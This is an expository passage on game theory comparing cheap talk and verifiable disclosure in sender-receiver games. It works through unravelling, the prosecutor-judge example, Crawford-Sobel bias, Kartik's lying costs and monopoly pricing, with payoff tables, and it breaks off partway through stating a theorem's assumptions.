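# Verifiable disclosure and cheap talk: which payoffs each can support

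## The two communication games and how their payoffs are compared

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication between two players. The sender knows something the receiver needs to know and sends a message. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action that affects them both. Economists use the model to study prosecutors addressing judges, firms addressing investors, and patients addressing insurers. The two players may want different things, so the receiver has to consider why the sender chose that message.

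There are two standard assumptions about what the sender can say. Under cheap talk, messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and every sender can send any message, so no message proves anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave this model its classic form. The sender observes a number and, in equilibrium, reveals only which of several ranges it falls in. Under verifiable disclosure, the sender may be vague or leave things out but cannot say anything false, because each message comes with evidence, such as audited accounts or a driving record. This model goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981.

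In some games, evidence expands what communication can achieve. In others, the ability to prove things eliminates outcomes that both players could have reached with words alone, because silence becomes suspicious when the sender could have offered proof. We compare the two models by the expected payoffs each can produce in equilibrium, which requires some definitions.

### One game, two message rules

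A type θ is drawn at random from a finite set Θ. Each type has a positive prior probability μ₀(θ), which both players know. The sender learns θ and picks a message m from M(θ), the set of messages available to that type. The receiver sees m but not θ and picks an action a. The sender then gets u_S(a, θ) and the receiver gets u_R(a, θ). Neither payoff depends directly on m, so the message affects payoffs only through the receiver's beliefs about θ.

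The two models differ in M(θ) and in nothing else. Under cheap talk all types share one set:

M(θ) = M for every θ.

The elements of M have no built-in meaning. The meaning of "guilty" depends on which types of sender use it, and if every type does, the receiver learns nothing from it.

Under rich disclosure a message is a set of types, which the receiver can read as the statement "my type is in this set", and the sender can make every such statement that is true:

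M(θ) = all subsets m of Θ that contain θ.

Three types, 1, 2 and 3, have seven non-empty subsets, and each type can send the four that contain it. Type 1 can send {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The message {1} proves that the type is 1, {1, 2} proves only that it is not 3, and {1, 2, 3} proves nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) both model evidence this way, with technical restrictions on the sets when there is a continuum of types.

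Both games are special cases of the model in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), where each type θ can have any non-empty set of messages M(θ). The game is cheap talk if all types have the same set, and rich disclosure if each type's set contains every true statement about it. Many cases lie in between, with coarser evidence than rich disclosure allows. For example, if there are three types and the sender can only reveal its type or stay silent, type 1 can send {1} or {1, 2, 3}, but it cannot prove "not type 3" without revealing its type.

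Cheap talk is not a special case of rich disclosure. Under rich disclosure, the full set Θ is the only message available to all types, and there is only one version of it, so types that send it cannot distinguish themselves by choosing different words, as they can in a cheap-talk game. It therefore does not automatically follow that a sender with evidence can do everything a sender with only words can.

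### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

A strategy for the sender gives, for each type θ, the probability σ(m | θ) of sending each available message m. A type may put all its probability on one message or may randomise over several, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A strategy for the receiver gives the probability ρ(a | m) of each action after each message. The receiver also holds a belief β(θ | m), the probability of each type given the message. If some type sends m with positive probability, Bayes' rule fixes this belief:

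β(θ | m) = μ₀(θ) σ(m | θ) / Σ μ₀(θ′) σ(m | θ′),

where the sum runs over all types θ′. The denominator is the overall probability of the message.

An equilibrium, here always a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, consists of the two strategies and the beliefs. Ali and colleagues and Titova and Zhang impose the same four conditions on them:

1. Sender optimality. Each type sends only messages that give it the highest payoff among those available to it, given how the receiver responds. A type that randomises must therefore get the same payoff from every message it uses.
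2. Receiver optimality. After every message, including messages that no type sends, the receiver's action maximises the receiver's expected payoff given the belief.
3. Bayes' rule. After any message that some type sends, the belief is the one in the formula above.
4. Respect for evidence. After every message, the belief gives zero probability to any type that could not have sent it.

Messages that some type sends are "on the path" of the equilibrium, and the others are "off the path". Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero after an off-path message, so it gives no belief, and the theory leaves the receiver some freedom in what to believe. This freedom matters because the sender's choice depends on how the receiver would react to messages that no type sends.

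Respect for evidence limits that freedom. On the path, the condition follows from Bayes' rule, because a type that cannot send m has σ(m | θ) = 0 and therefore gets probability zero. Off the path, it must be assumed separately. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) states it for both cases, requiring the receiver to rule out any state in which the observed message would have been unavailable. After the unexpected message {1, 2}, the receiver may divide probability between types 1 and 2 in any way but must assign zero to type 3. Equilibrium constructions often use a skeptical belief, under which the receiver attributes an unexpected message to whichever type in the set makes sending it least profitable.

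Under cheap talk the evidence condition rules nothing out, since every type can send every message. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, point out that cheap-talk games have the same outcomes under perfect Bayesian equilibrium as under Nash equilibrium, a weaker notion that places no requirement on reactions to messages nobody sends. This is because the receiver can treat an unexpected message exactly like one the sender does use, so nobody gains by sending it. With evidence, the receiver can't always do this. If type 1 unexpectedly sends {1}, the receiver must believe it and act accordingly.

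### Checking an equilibrium: the prosecutor and the judge

The standard two-type example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and innocent with probability 0.7. A judge, the receiver, convicts or acquits, and gets 1 for the just decision and 0 for the unjust one. A prosecutor, the sender, gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge is willing to convict once the probability of guilt reaches one half.

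Suppose first that the prosecutor knows the truth and can only talk. Let both types of prosecutor say "guilty", and let the judge keep the prior belief of 0.3 whatever the prosecutor says. The judge then always acquits, so neither type gains by saying something else, and the four conditions hold. This is called babbling because the messages carry no information.

The only possible outcome is that the judge always acquits. Both types of prosecutor want a conviction and can use every word, so both use only words that give the highest chance of one. If that chance were positive, the judge would have to assign guilt a probability of at least 0.5 after every word the prosecutor uses. But these probabilities, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior of 0.3, so they cannot all be at least 0.5. The prosecutor's payoff is therefore 0 and the judge's is 0.7.

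Now suppose the prosecutor has evidence and can send {guilty}, {innocent} or the vague message {guilty, innocent}. Suppose also that the prosecutor proves guilt when the defendant is guilty and is vague otherwise. After {guilty}, the judge must believe the defendant is guilty, and convicts. After the vague message, the judge infers by Bayes' rule that the defendant is certainly innocent, because the prosecutor sends it only in that case, and acquits. The prosecutor never sends {innocent}, but respect for evidence requires the judge to believe the defendant is innocent after that message too. The prosecutor can't gain by deviating, since the payoff is already at its maximum of 1 when the defendant is guilty, and both available messages lead to acquittal when the defendant is innocent. This is therefore an equilibrium. The prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.3, and the judge's is 1 because the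 judge never errs.

The payoffs are again unique. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant can always secure a conviction by proving guilt. If the vague message led to conviction with any positive probability, every prosecutor with an innocent defendant would send it. The probability of guilt given that message would then be at most 0.3, so the judge would acquit.

Without the fourth condition, the babbling payoffs would again be possible. Suppose both types send the vague message and the judge acquits after every message, including {guilty}, which the judge would take as a sign of innocence even though it proves guilt. Bayes' rule does not exclude this absurd belief, because nobody sends {guilty}, and the other three conditions hold. The fourth condition excludes it by restricting what the judge can believe even after a message that nobody sends.

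### Payoff profiles and their common upper bound

A payoff profile is the pair of expected payoffs, the sender's and the receiver's, computed before chance draws the type. For player i, which is S or R, the strategies above give

U_i = Σ μ₀(θ) σ(m | θ) ρ(a | m) u_i(a, θ),

with the sum running over all types, messages and actions. Ali and colleagues call a profile supportable if some equilibrium of the communication game yields it. In the judge's game cheap talk supports only (0, 0.7), and rich disclosure supports only (0.3, 1).

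They call a profile achievable if it arises when some information structure informs the receiver, who then acts optimally. An information structure is a fixed rule that generates a signal, possibly at random, from the true type, like a laboratory test that nobody can tamper with. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the only restriction Bayes' rule puts on the beliefs an information structure can create is that they average to the prior. The commitment payoff is the most the sender can get by choosing the information structure before learning the type and committing to whatever signal it generates.

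Under either message rule, every supportable profile is achievable. Suppose we replace the sender in any equilibrium with a machine that sends m with probability σ(m | θ) when the type is θ. This machine is an information structure. The formula for the receiver's belief contains only the prior and these probabilities, so his belief is the same as in equilibrium and the response ρ remains optimal. Types, messages and actions therefore have the same joint distribution as before, and both expected payoffs are unchanged.

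The argument does not depend on M(θ), so it holds for cheap talk, rich disclosure and everything in between. The profiles that either technology can support belong to the same achievable set, and neither technology can give the sender more than the commitment payoff. Kamenica and Lin state this bound for any communication protocol. In both games the receiver can ignore the message, so his expected payoff is never lower than what he would get by acting on the prior.

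The argument drops sender optimality, which is why the converse can fail. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, define commitment this way. They keep Bayes' rule and the receiver's optimal response but do not require that the sender want to send the messages.

We can work out the whole set of achievable payoffs for the judge's game. Let g be the probability that the defendant is guilty and the judge convicts, and h the probability that the defendant is innocent and the judge convicts. The prosecutor's payoff is g + h, and the judge's is g + (0.7 − h). Conviction is optimal for the judge when g is at least h, and with these priors acquittal is then optimal in the remaining cases. So g can be anything from 0 to 0.3, and h anything from 0 to g. The achievable payoffs, with the prosecutor's listed first, form a triangle with corners (0, 0.7), (0.3, 1) and (0.6,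 0.7).

Cheap talk supports the first corner and disclosure the second. The third is the commitment outcome, which Kamenica and Gentzkow derive. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so with probability 3/7 for an innocent one. The judge therefore sees a "guilty" report with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and then believes the defendant is guilty with probability one half, just enough to convict. Kamenica and Lin note that a prosecutor who could commit but not randomise would do best with a fully informative investigation. The conviction rate would then be 30 percent, the same payoff that disclosure gives without commitment.

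| | Prosecutor's payoff, guilty defendant | Prosecutor's payoff, innocent defendant | Prosecutor's expected payoff | Judge's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rich disclosure | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Commitment | 1 | 3/7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The first two columns give the payoffs for each type, or interim payoffs. The last two give the payoffs before anyone knows the type, or ex ante payoffs. Comparisons of technologies usually use ex ante payoffs, but a sender who already knows the type acts on interim ones, so the commitment outcome cannot be achieved in the judge's game. The 3/7 in the table averages the payoffs from a report that leads to conviction and one that leads to acquittal. As Titova and Zhang explain, a prosecutor who knows the defendant is innocent and can choose between the two reports would always send the one that leads to conviction.

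Ex ante payoffs can also hide differences between types. Ali and colleagues construct equilibria whose expected payoffs are close to those of a given information structure, but individual types may still do noticeably better or worse than under that structure. *Persuasion and Welfare* (2021) studies which type-by-type payoff profiles a single information structure can produce. In one of its examples, no structure gives every type its maximum payoff at once, because the best policy for one type sometimes reveals that an individual belongs to the other type.

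### What "supports more" can mean

The most demanding comparison is inclusion of payoff sets, which requires one technology to support every payoff profile that the other supports and at least one more. Weaker comparisons use only the sender's best equilibrium payoff under each technology, or only the receiver's. These comparisons can give different results, even in the judge's game.

When the probability of guilt is 0.3, moving from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure raises the prosecutor's best payoff from 0 to 0.3 and the judge's from 0.7 to 1. Still, neither technology's set of supported payoff profiles contains the other's, because each set has exactly one profile and the two profiles differ.

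The answer changes when the prior probability of guilt rises to 0.6. The judge now convicts without further information. Under cheap talk, every message in use must again give the same chance of conviction. At least one message must leave the judge believing in guilt with probability above one half, so that chance is 1, and the only supportable profile is (1, 0.6). Disclosure supports this profile too, since both types can send the vague message and the judge convicts. But it also supports (0.6, 1), in which the prosecutor proves guilt whenever possible and the judge treats vagueness as a sign of innocence. The payoff profiles supported by cheap talk are therefore a strict subset of those supported by disclosure. The prosecutor's best payoff is the same in both games and the judge's best is higher under disclosure, but the prosecutor does worse than under cheap talk if the players settle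 on the revealing equilibrium.

The theoretical literature answers the general question differently for three classes of games. In the first, every group of types that sends a common message contains a type that would rather prove what it is. Grossman and Milgrom showed that such groups unravel, so all types are revealed when evidence is available, and the less informative outcomes that cheap talk allows are ruled out. In the second, the sender is worst off when the receiver knows the type exactly, as in many pricing and insurance problems. Ali and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, disclosure can approximate every achievable payoff profile, including all those that cheap talk supports. In the third, the sender cares only about the receiver's action and not about the type, and neither technology is better in general. Titova and Zhang observe that, depending on the players'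 preferences, every disclosure equilibrium may give the sender a higher ex ante payoff than every cheap-talk equilibrium, or the reverse.

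## When evidence forces full revelation and removes cheap-talk outcomes

Because a receiver can ignore words but not proof, giving the sender more words never removes an equilibrium, but giving the sender evidence can. When the sender proves that the type is θ, the receiver takes the action that is best for the receiver given that type. Call that action a_R(θ). Under rich disclosure every type has this option, so in any equilibrium type θ gets at least

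u_S(a_R(θ), θ).

Cheap talk does not guarantee this minimum. Any cheap-talk outcome that leaves some type below its minimum stops being an equilibrium outcome once the sender has evidence. In many games, only full revelation gives every type at least its minimum, so disclosure supports a single payoff profile, which cheap talk may be unable to support.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a monopolist who knows its product's quality and sells to buyers who do not. The seller can be vague or silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check any statement after the sale at no cost and hold the seller to a guarantee. Grossman also assumed that the seller would never deal with these buyers again, which gives it the strongest motive to hide bad quality.

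His example is a seller of boxed apples. Suppose that sellers whose boxes hold three, six or seven apples all say "three, six or seven". Buyers think the three numbers equally likely and pay a dollar for each apple they expect. This pool breaks up from the top:

1. Buyers expect 16/3 apples on average and pay $5.33. A seller with seven apples can prove it and get $7, so that seller leaves the pool.
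2. Buyers realise this and attribute the vague statement to sellers with three or six apples. They now pay $4.50, so the seller with six apples proves it and gets $6.
3. Only the seller with three apples still makes the vague statement, and buyers pay $3 for the box.

Grossman applies the same reasoning to silence. If buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, they assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. They also assume that "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

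If sellers of different quality made the same statement in equilibrium, buyers would pay a price strictly between what they would pay for the worst product in that group and what they would pay for the best. The seller of the best product would then earn more by proving its quality, so no such equilibrium exists. Full revelation is an equilibrium when buyers attribute every vague statement to the worst seller who could truthfully make it, because no seller then gains by being vague. In this model, a law compelling sellers to disclose would have no further effect if lying were already illegal.

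Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result by comparing averages. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data, x, about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer purchases more when expected quality is higher. Let v(x) be the expected quality given all the data, and w(x) the buyer's estimate after the salesman's equilibrium report. The salesman could always reveal all of x, so w(x) is at least v(x) for every x. Bayes' rule implies that v and w have the same average, the expected quality before anyone sees data. Since w is never below v, the two must be equal, except perhaps in cases with probability zero. The buyer therefore learns everything that matters for the purchase.

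Both arguments hold only if the receiver's response changes whenever the receiver's beliefs change. They fail for the judge who already thinks guilt 60 percent likely, because proof of guilt gains the prosecutor nothing. But prices and quantities usually respond to small changes in expected quality. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu 2022) extends Milgrom's result to any receiver with diminishing marginal utility, if the sender can prove every true statement and always prefers higher actions.

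### A sender who always wants a higher action

Let the type θ be uniform on [0, 1], and let the receiver's payoff from action a be −(a − θ)². The receiver's best action is then the expected value of θ. The sender's payoff is √a, whatever the type.

Under cheap talk, every message the sender uses must lead to the same action, for the same reason as in the judge's game. The receiver's actions must also average to the prior mean of θ, which is 1/2, so the receiver always chooses 1/2. A message could still reveal some information, such as the distance of θ from 1/2, without changing the action or the payoffs. The sender gets √0.5, or about 0.707, and the receiver gets minus the variance of θ, or −1/12.

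With rich evidence, pooling is no longer an equilibrium outcome. A sender of type 0.81, for example, gets 0.707 in the pool but could prove its type and get √0.81 = 0.9. Every other type above 1/2 also gains by proving its type. Full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome, by the unravelling argument. The receiver's payoff rises to 0, and the sender's expected payoff is the average of √θ over the interval, which is 2/3.

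Evidence therefore lowers the sender's expected payoff from 0.707 to 0.667, even though the sender can choose not to use it. High types gain by proving their type, but low types lose more than high types gain, so before learning the type, this sender would prefer to have no evidence.

Whether the sender does better under cheap talk or disclosure depends on the curvature of the sender's payoff. If the payoff is a² instead of √a, the same arguments lead to the same actions under each technology, but the sender gets 1/4 under cheap talk and 1/3 under disclosure. A sender with payoff √a prefers a certain action of 1/2 to an uncertain action with the same average, while a sender with payoff a² prefers the uncertain action. A sender with payoff a is indifferent.

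| Sender's payoff function | Cheap talk (sender, receiver) | Rich disclosure (sender, receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| √a | (0.707, −1/12) | (2/3, 0) |
| a | (1/2, −1/12) | (1/2, 0) |
| a² | (1/4, −1/12) | (1/3, 0) |

In all three cases each technology supports exactly one payoff profile, and the two profiles differ.

### A sender with a moderate bias

In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, the type is again uniform on [0, 1] and the receiver's payoff is again −(a − θ)². The sender's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so the sender wants the action to exceed the type by a fixed bias b. If b = 0.1, a sender of type 0.5 prefers the action 0.6 to any other, including 1.

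This limited conflict leaves some room for cheap talk. Suppose types below a cut c say "low" and types above it say "high". The receiver responds with the midpoints of the two intervals, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two actions, so the sender's ideal action c + 0.1 must lie halfway between them:

c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The receiver therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The same indifference condition requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals of lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8 would have a total length of at least 1.2, but the type space has length 1. Cheap talk therefore has only two equilibrium outcomes, babbling and the two-interval outcome.

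The receiver's expected loss from an interval of length L is L³/12, which includes the probability that the type falls in that interval. With two intervals, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. The sender's loss is larger by b² = 0.01, because the receiver's action is correct on average and the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher.

Under rich disclosure, no pool can survive. Let a be the receiver's response to a pool, which must contain types above a. Such a type θ wants θ + 0.1, so it loses more than 0.01 in the pool and exactly 0.01 if it proves its type. Full revelation is an equilibrium because the receiver can attribute any vague message to the lowest type that could have sent it. A vague message then leads to an action at or below the sender's true type, and the sender wants a higher one.

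| Equilibrium outcome, b = 0.1 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, babbling | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Cheap talk, two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Rich disclosure | 0 | 0.010 |

Evidence again removes every cheap-talk outcome, but here both players do better in expectation. The sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus 0.01, so before learning the type, the sender also wants the receiver to be well informed.

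Some types still do worse under disclosure. Type 0.55 gets its ideal action of 0.65 under cheap talk, but 0.55 under disclosure. All types below 0.15 and between 0.45 and 0.65, together 35 percent of the total, prefer the two-interval outcome. They cannot preserve it, because the higher types in each interval would prove their types instead. Type 1, for instance, loses 0.2025 in the upper interval but only 0.01 by proving its type.

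### When full revelation exists, and when nothing else does

Grossman's seller and Milgrom's salesman always want the receiver to think better of the product. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, replace this assumption with weaker ones that hold in every game with Crawford and Sobel's preferences. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, restates their conditions and extends them to coarser evidence.

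The condition for existence concerns the receiver's response to vagueness. Suppose every type can prove itself. A fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if, for every set m that the sender can prove, the receiver can draw a worst-case inference. This is a type t*, in the set or between two of its members, such that

u_S(a_R(t*), θ) ≤ u_S(a_R(θ), θ) for every θ in m.

In words, no type in the set would rather have the receiver mistake it for t* than recognise it. The receiver can then answer the vague message m with a_R(t*), and no type gains by sending m. If some set has no such t*, some type would rather send the message than reveal itself, whatever the receiver infers from the message.

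Uniqueness requires further conditions. When both players' ideal actions rise with the type, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver, or always a lower one. Under the same assumption, it is also the only outcome if the sender wants a lower action than the receiver at types below some point and a higher one above it. Mathis gives the example of a doctor who advises a patient about surgery. Both want more surgery when the condition is worse, but the doctor wants less than the patient if the patient is fairly healthy and more if the patient is very ill.

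This works because, in any pool, either the highest or the lowest type gains by proving itself. The receiver's response to the pool lies strictly between the receiver's ideal actions for those two types. If the sender wants an action at least as high as the receiver does at the highest type, that type gains, since proof raises the action towards its ideal. Otherwise, under the conditions above, the sender wants a lower action than the receiver does throughout the pool, and the lowest type gains.

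If the difference changes sign in the opposite direction, pooling can still be an equilibrium. Suppose the sender always wants the action 1/2, the receiver wants to match the type, types are uniform on [0, 1] and both players have quadratic losses. If every type sends the vague message, the receiver chooses 1/2 and no type can do better by deviating. The sender's expected loss is 0 and the receiver's is 1/12. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, because the receiver can attribute any vague message to the type farthest from 1/2 among those that could have sent it. The sender's expected loss is then 1/12 and the receiver's is 0.

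The conditions for a fully revealing equilibrium to exist are easier to satisfy than those for uniqueness. Existence requires only one discouraging belief after each message that no type sends in that equilibrium, and the receiver is free to hold such a belief. Uniqueness requires that some member of every possible pool strictly gain by leaving. Bayes' rule fixes the receiver's beliefs after messages that pools send, so the receiver cannot choose a discouraging one.

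Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, call a sender conservative if, as in the example, there is a type at which the players agree and some nearby types prefer the agreed action to full revelation. Under their assumptions, pooling equilibria exist if a positive share of types have this preference. The receiver prefers full revelation to any such equilibrium. The sender prefers the pooling equilibrium, because any type in a pool could have used evidence to reveal itself and so must do at least as well in the pool. Full revelation is therefore the sender's worst equilibrium outcome under rich disclosure.

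Full revelation can occur even when some types cannot prove exactly what they are. Mathis shows that if the sender always wants a higher action, proof of the form "my type is at least θ" is enough, as in the apple example. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) studies when a fully revealing equilibrium exists in more general games, where players make public announcements before they act.

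### What stops unravelling

When disclosure is costly, the worst types can avoid revealing themselves. Suppose types are uniform on [0, 1] and the sender's payoff equals the action, minus 0.1 if the sender provides proof. Types below 0.2 then stay silent, and the receiver responds with their average, 0.1. Type 0.2 is indifferent because proof also gives it 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Ali and colleagues trace this obstacle to full revelation to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). They also point to naive receivers, who do not draw the right conclusion from silence.

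Costly proof does not always change the payoffs. Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. Every seller then offers a full warranty, because buyers infer that a product with less coverage is not worth its price. Buyers never learn the quality, but the warranty insures them completely, so they pay what they would if they knew it.

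A second obstacle to full revelation is doubt about whether the sender has any evidence, which Dye modelled in 1985. In the same uniform example, suppose proof is free but the sender knows the type only with probability 0.9. An uninformed sender has to stay silent, so silence no longer proves bad news. Informed senders hide types below about 0.24, which is the receiver's estimate of the type after silence. If the probability of being informed falls to one half, they hide types below about 0.41. Hummel and colleagues prove that such doubt rules out full revelation for almost all preferences in their model.

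Full revelation can also fail when the receiver can't take in all the evidence. In a variant of Milgrom's model where the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. Full revelation can also fail if there is no worst type. Hummel and colleagues show that if the sender always wants a higher action and types have no lower bound, a fully vague message always attracts some type, because whatever action it leads to, slightly lower types would gain by sending it.

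In all these cases, at least some types would like the receiver to know the truth. But a buyer facing a monopolist would not want the seller to know exactly how much they would pay, because the seller would then charge that much.

### Lying costs between the two extremes

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) considers the cases between cheap talk, where lying has no cost, and disclosure, where lying is impossible. Each message has a literal meaning, "my type is x", and a sender of type t who sends it incurs a cost that rises with the distance between x and t. The cost may come from audits, the effort of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. Kartik's main example adds a cost of k(x − t)² to Crawford and Sobel's uniform-quadratic model, so the game is cheap talk when k is 0.

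In the equilibria that Kartik studies, low types reveal themselves and high types pool on the highest claims. Almost every type exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so the receiver is not systematically misled. A sender who told the truth would therefore appear to be a lower type.

Let ρ(t) be the type that t claims to be. By imitating a slightly higher type, the sender moves the action closer to the ideal but has to tell a bigger lie. For types that reveal themselves, the marginal gain 2b must equal the marginal cost 2k(ρ(t) − t)ρ′(t), so

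ρ′(t) = b / (k(ρ(t) − t)).

The lowest type tells the truth, and the exaggeration grows with the type towards b/k. The claim reaches 1, the highest possible claim, at some type below t = 1, so some high types must pool at any finite k.

With b = 0.1 and k = 1, Kartik's equations imply that types below about 0.862 reveal themselves and the rest all claim to be type 1. A sender of type 0.5 claims to be about 0.6, and the receiver correctly infers 0.5. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender's loss is about 0.019, compared with 0.010 under disclosure and 0.041 under cheap talk. Almost half of the sender's loss, 0.009, comes from lying costs, even though the lies hardly mislead the receiver. As k increases, claims approach the truth and these costs disappear.

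Kartik also lets the sender be vague at no cost, which brings the model closer to disclosure. Here the sender always wants to appear to be the highest type. The earlier equilibria still hold if the receiver treats a vague claim as a claim to be the lowest type it includes. As the lying-cost parameter k approaches 0, all types claim to be the highest and the receiver learns nothing. As k grows without limit, the equilibria approach full revelation. The receiver can therefore learn almost everything even when lying is possible, as long as lying is costly enough.

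Easier verification can also affect what the sender chooses to learn. In the examples above, the sender knows the type from the start and, with payoff √a, is worse off having evidence. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who gathers information in secret and can misreport it only to a limited extent. Making this sender's claims more verifiable is beneficial in much the same way as giving them more commitment power.

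## When evidence supports everything cheap talk supports, and more

A buyer facing a monopolist gains nothing by proving how much she would pay. If she proves that a good is worth 80 cents to her, the seller charges 80 cents, leaving her no better off than if she hadn't bought it. Buyers with different valuations can therefore pool by sending the same message, since none of them gains by proving her own valuation.

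Ali and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, disclosure equilibria in games of this kind can come arbitrarily close to any achievable payoff profile, including every profile that cheap talk supports. In monopoly pricing, cheap talk supports one profile, while disclosure can approximate every profile in a triangle.

### Monopoly pricing with words alone

A buyer (the sender) wants one unit of a good from a seller (the receiver). Its value to her, θ, is uniform on [0, 1], and only she knows it. The seller has no costs. He reads her message and names a price a, which she accepts or rejects. If she accepts, she gets θ − a and he gets a. Otherwise both get 0.

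If a seller with no information charges a price a, he sells with probability 1 − a and earns a(1 − a) on average. His best price is 1/2, which earns him 1/4. The buyer purchases if her value is above 1/2, and then gains 1/4 on average, so her expected payoff is 1/8. If her value is below 1/2, she goes without the good, even though it costs nothing to supply. The two players together get 3/8 of a possible 1/2.

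Cheap talk cannot change this. In any cheap-talk equilibrium, let p be the lowest price the seller charges after a message that some buyer sends. Every buyer with a value above p sends a message that leads to p, and buyers with values below p buy nothing. The seller therefore earns p(1 − p). He could earn 1/4 by ignoring the messages and charging 1/2, so p must be 1/2. The only payoff profile that cheap talk can support is (1/8, 1/4), with the buyer's payoff first.

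So far the seller has set one price after each message, but the conclusion also holds if the seller randomises. With uniform values, no selling scheme that lets buyers choose freely among its terms earns more than 1/4, and only a scheme equivalent to a price of 1/2 earns that much.

### What proof adds

Now suppose the buyer has rich evidence. Buyers with values up to 1/2 prove "at most 1/2", and the others prove "at least 1/2".

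The seller still charges 1/2 after the message "at least 1/2", and every buyer who sends it buys. After "at most 1/2", he charges 1/4, and buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 buy. These extra sales add 1/32 to the buyer's expected payoff and 1/16 to the seller's, for payoffs of (5/32, 5/16). Both players gain because the seller can now serve some low-value buyers without lowering his price to the others.

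A buyer with a value of 0.9 would like to pay 1/4, but she cannot prove her value is at most 1/2. If she sends a message that no buyer uses in equilibrium, the seller assumes she has the highest value the message allows and charges that amount, which leaves her with no surplus.

The lower pool can split in the same way, and so can the lower half of that. After n cuts the buyer's expected payoff is 1/6 − 1/(24 × 4ⁿ) and the seller's is 1/3 − 1/(12 × 4ⁿ).

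| Pools | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, as under cheap talk | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Two | 5/32 | 5/16 | 15/32 |
| Three | 21/128 | 21/64 | 63/128 |
| Halving without end | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Every value revealed | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No division into finitely many intervals gives the buyer more than 1/6. One pool gives her 1/8. Suppose that some number of pools gives her at most 1/6, and add a top pool from c to 1. The pools below c then give her at most c²/6, since halving the range of values quarters the payoff. If c is at least 1/2, the seller charges c in the top pool, and her total is at most

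(1 − c)²/2 + c²/6.

This expression is convex in c, so it is largest at an endpoint, and it equals 1/6 at both c = 1/2 and c = 1. If c is below 1/2, the seller charges 1/2 in the top pool, and the buyer's total is at most 1/8 + c²/6, which is less than 1/6. To get more than 1/6, the buyer needs pools that combine separate ranges of values.

The buyer gains nothing if her only choice is between proving her exact value and staying silent. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) studies this more limited kind of evidence as well as evidence in the form of intervals. With uniform values, any buyer who values the good at more than the price following silence stays silent. If that price were below 1/2, the seller could raise it to 1/2, still sell to every buyer with a value above 1/2, and earn more. Silence therefore leads to a price of at least 1/2, and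 the buyer gets at most 1/8. Such evidence can still help the seller. If all buyers with values below 1/2 prove their values, the payoffs are (1/8, 3/8).

### The triangle of achievable payoffs

*The Limits of Price Discrimination*, by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), characterises the payoffs that can arise when a monopolist has some information about buyers. The buyer must get at least 0, because she can refuse to buy. The seller must get at least his uninformed profit, because he can ignore the information. Their payoffs cannot add up to more than the total value of the good. Bergemann and colleagues proved that there are no other constraints. For uniform values, the achievable (buyer, seller) payoffs form a triangle with corners (0, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) and (0, 1/2).

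Full revelation gives the corner (0, 1/2). The corner (1/4, 1/4) is best for the buyer and gives her twice her cheap-talk payoff, while the seller earns no more than he would without information. To reach it, the information structure must sort buyers into groups in which the lowest value is as profitable a price as 1/2. The seller then charges each group its lowest value, so every buyer gets the good. At (0, 1/4), the seller also gains nothing from the information, but the only buyers he serves pay their full value.

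The cheap-talk profile (1/8, 1/4) is the midpoint of the side joining these last two corners. Ali and colleagues prove that disclosure equilibria can approximate every point in the triangle.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The general theorem covers any receiver action, including a price, a policy or a menu of contracts. As before, a_R(θ) is the receiver's best action for a known type θ, but ties are now broken against the sender.

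1. No type strictly gains by revealing itself. For every type θ, every belief that includes θ, and every action a that is optimal for the receiver under that belief,

   u_S(a, θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(θ), θ).

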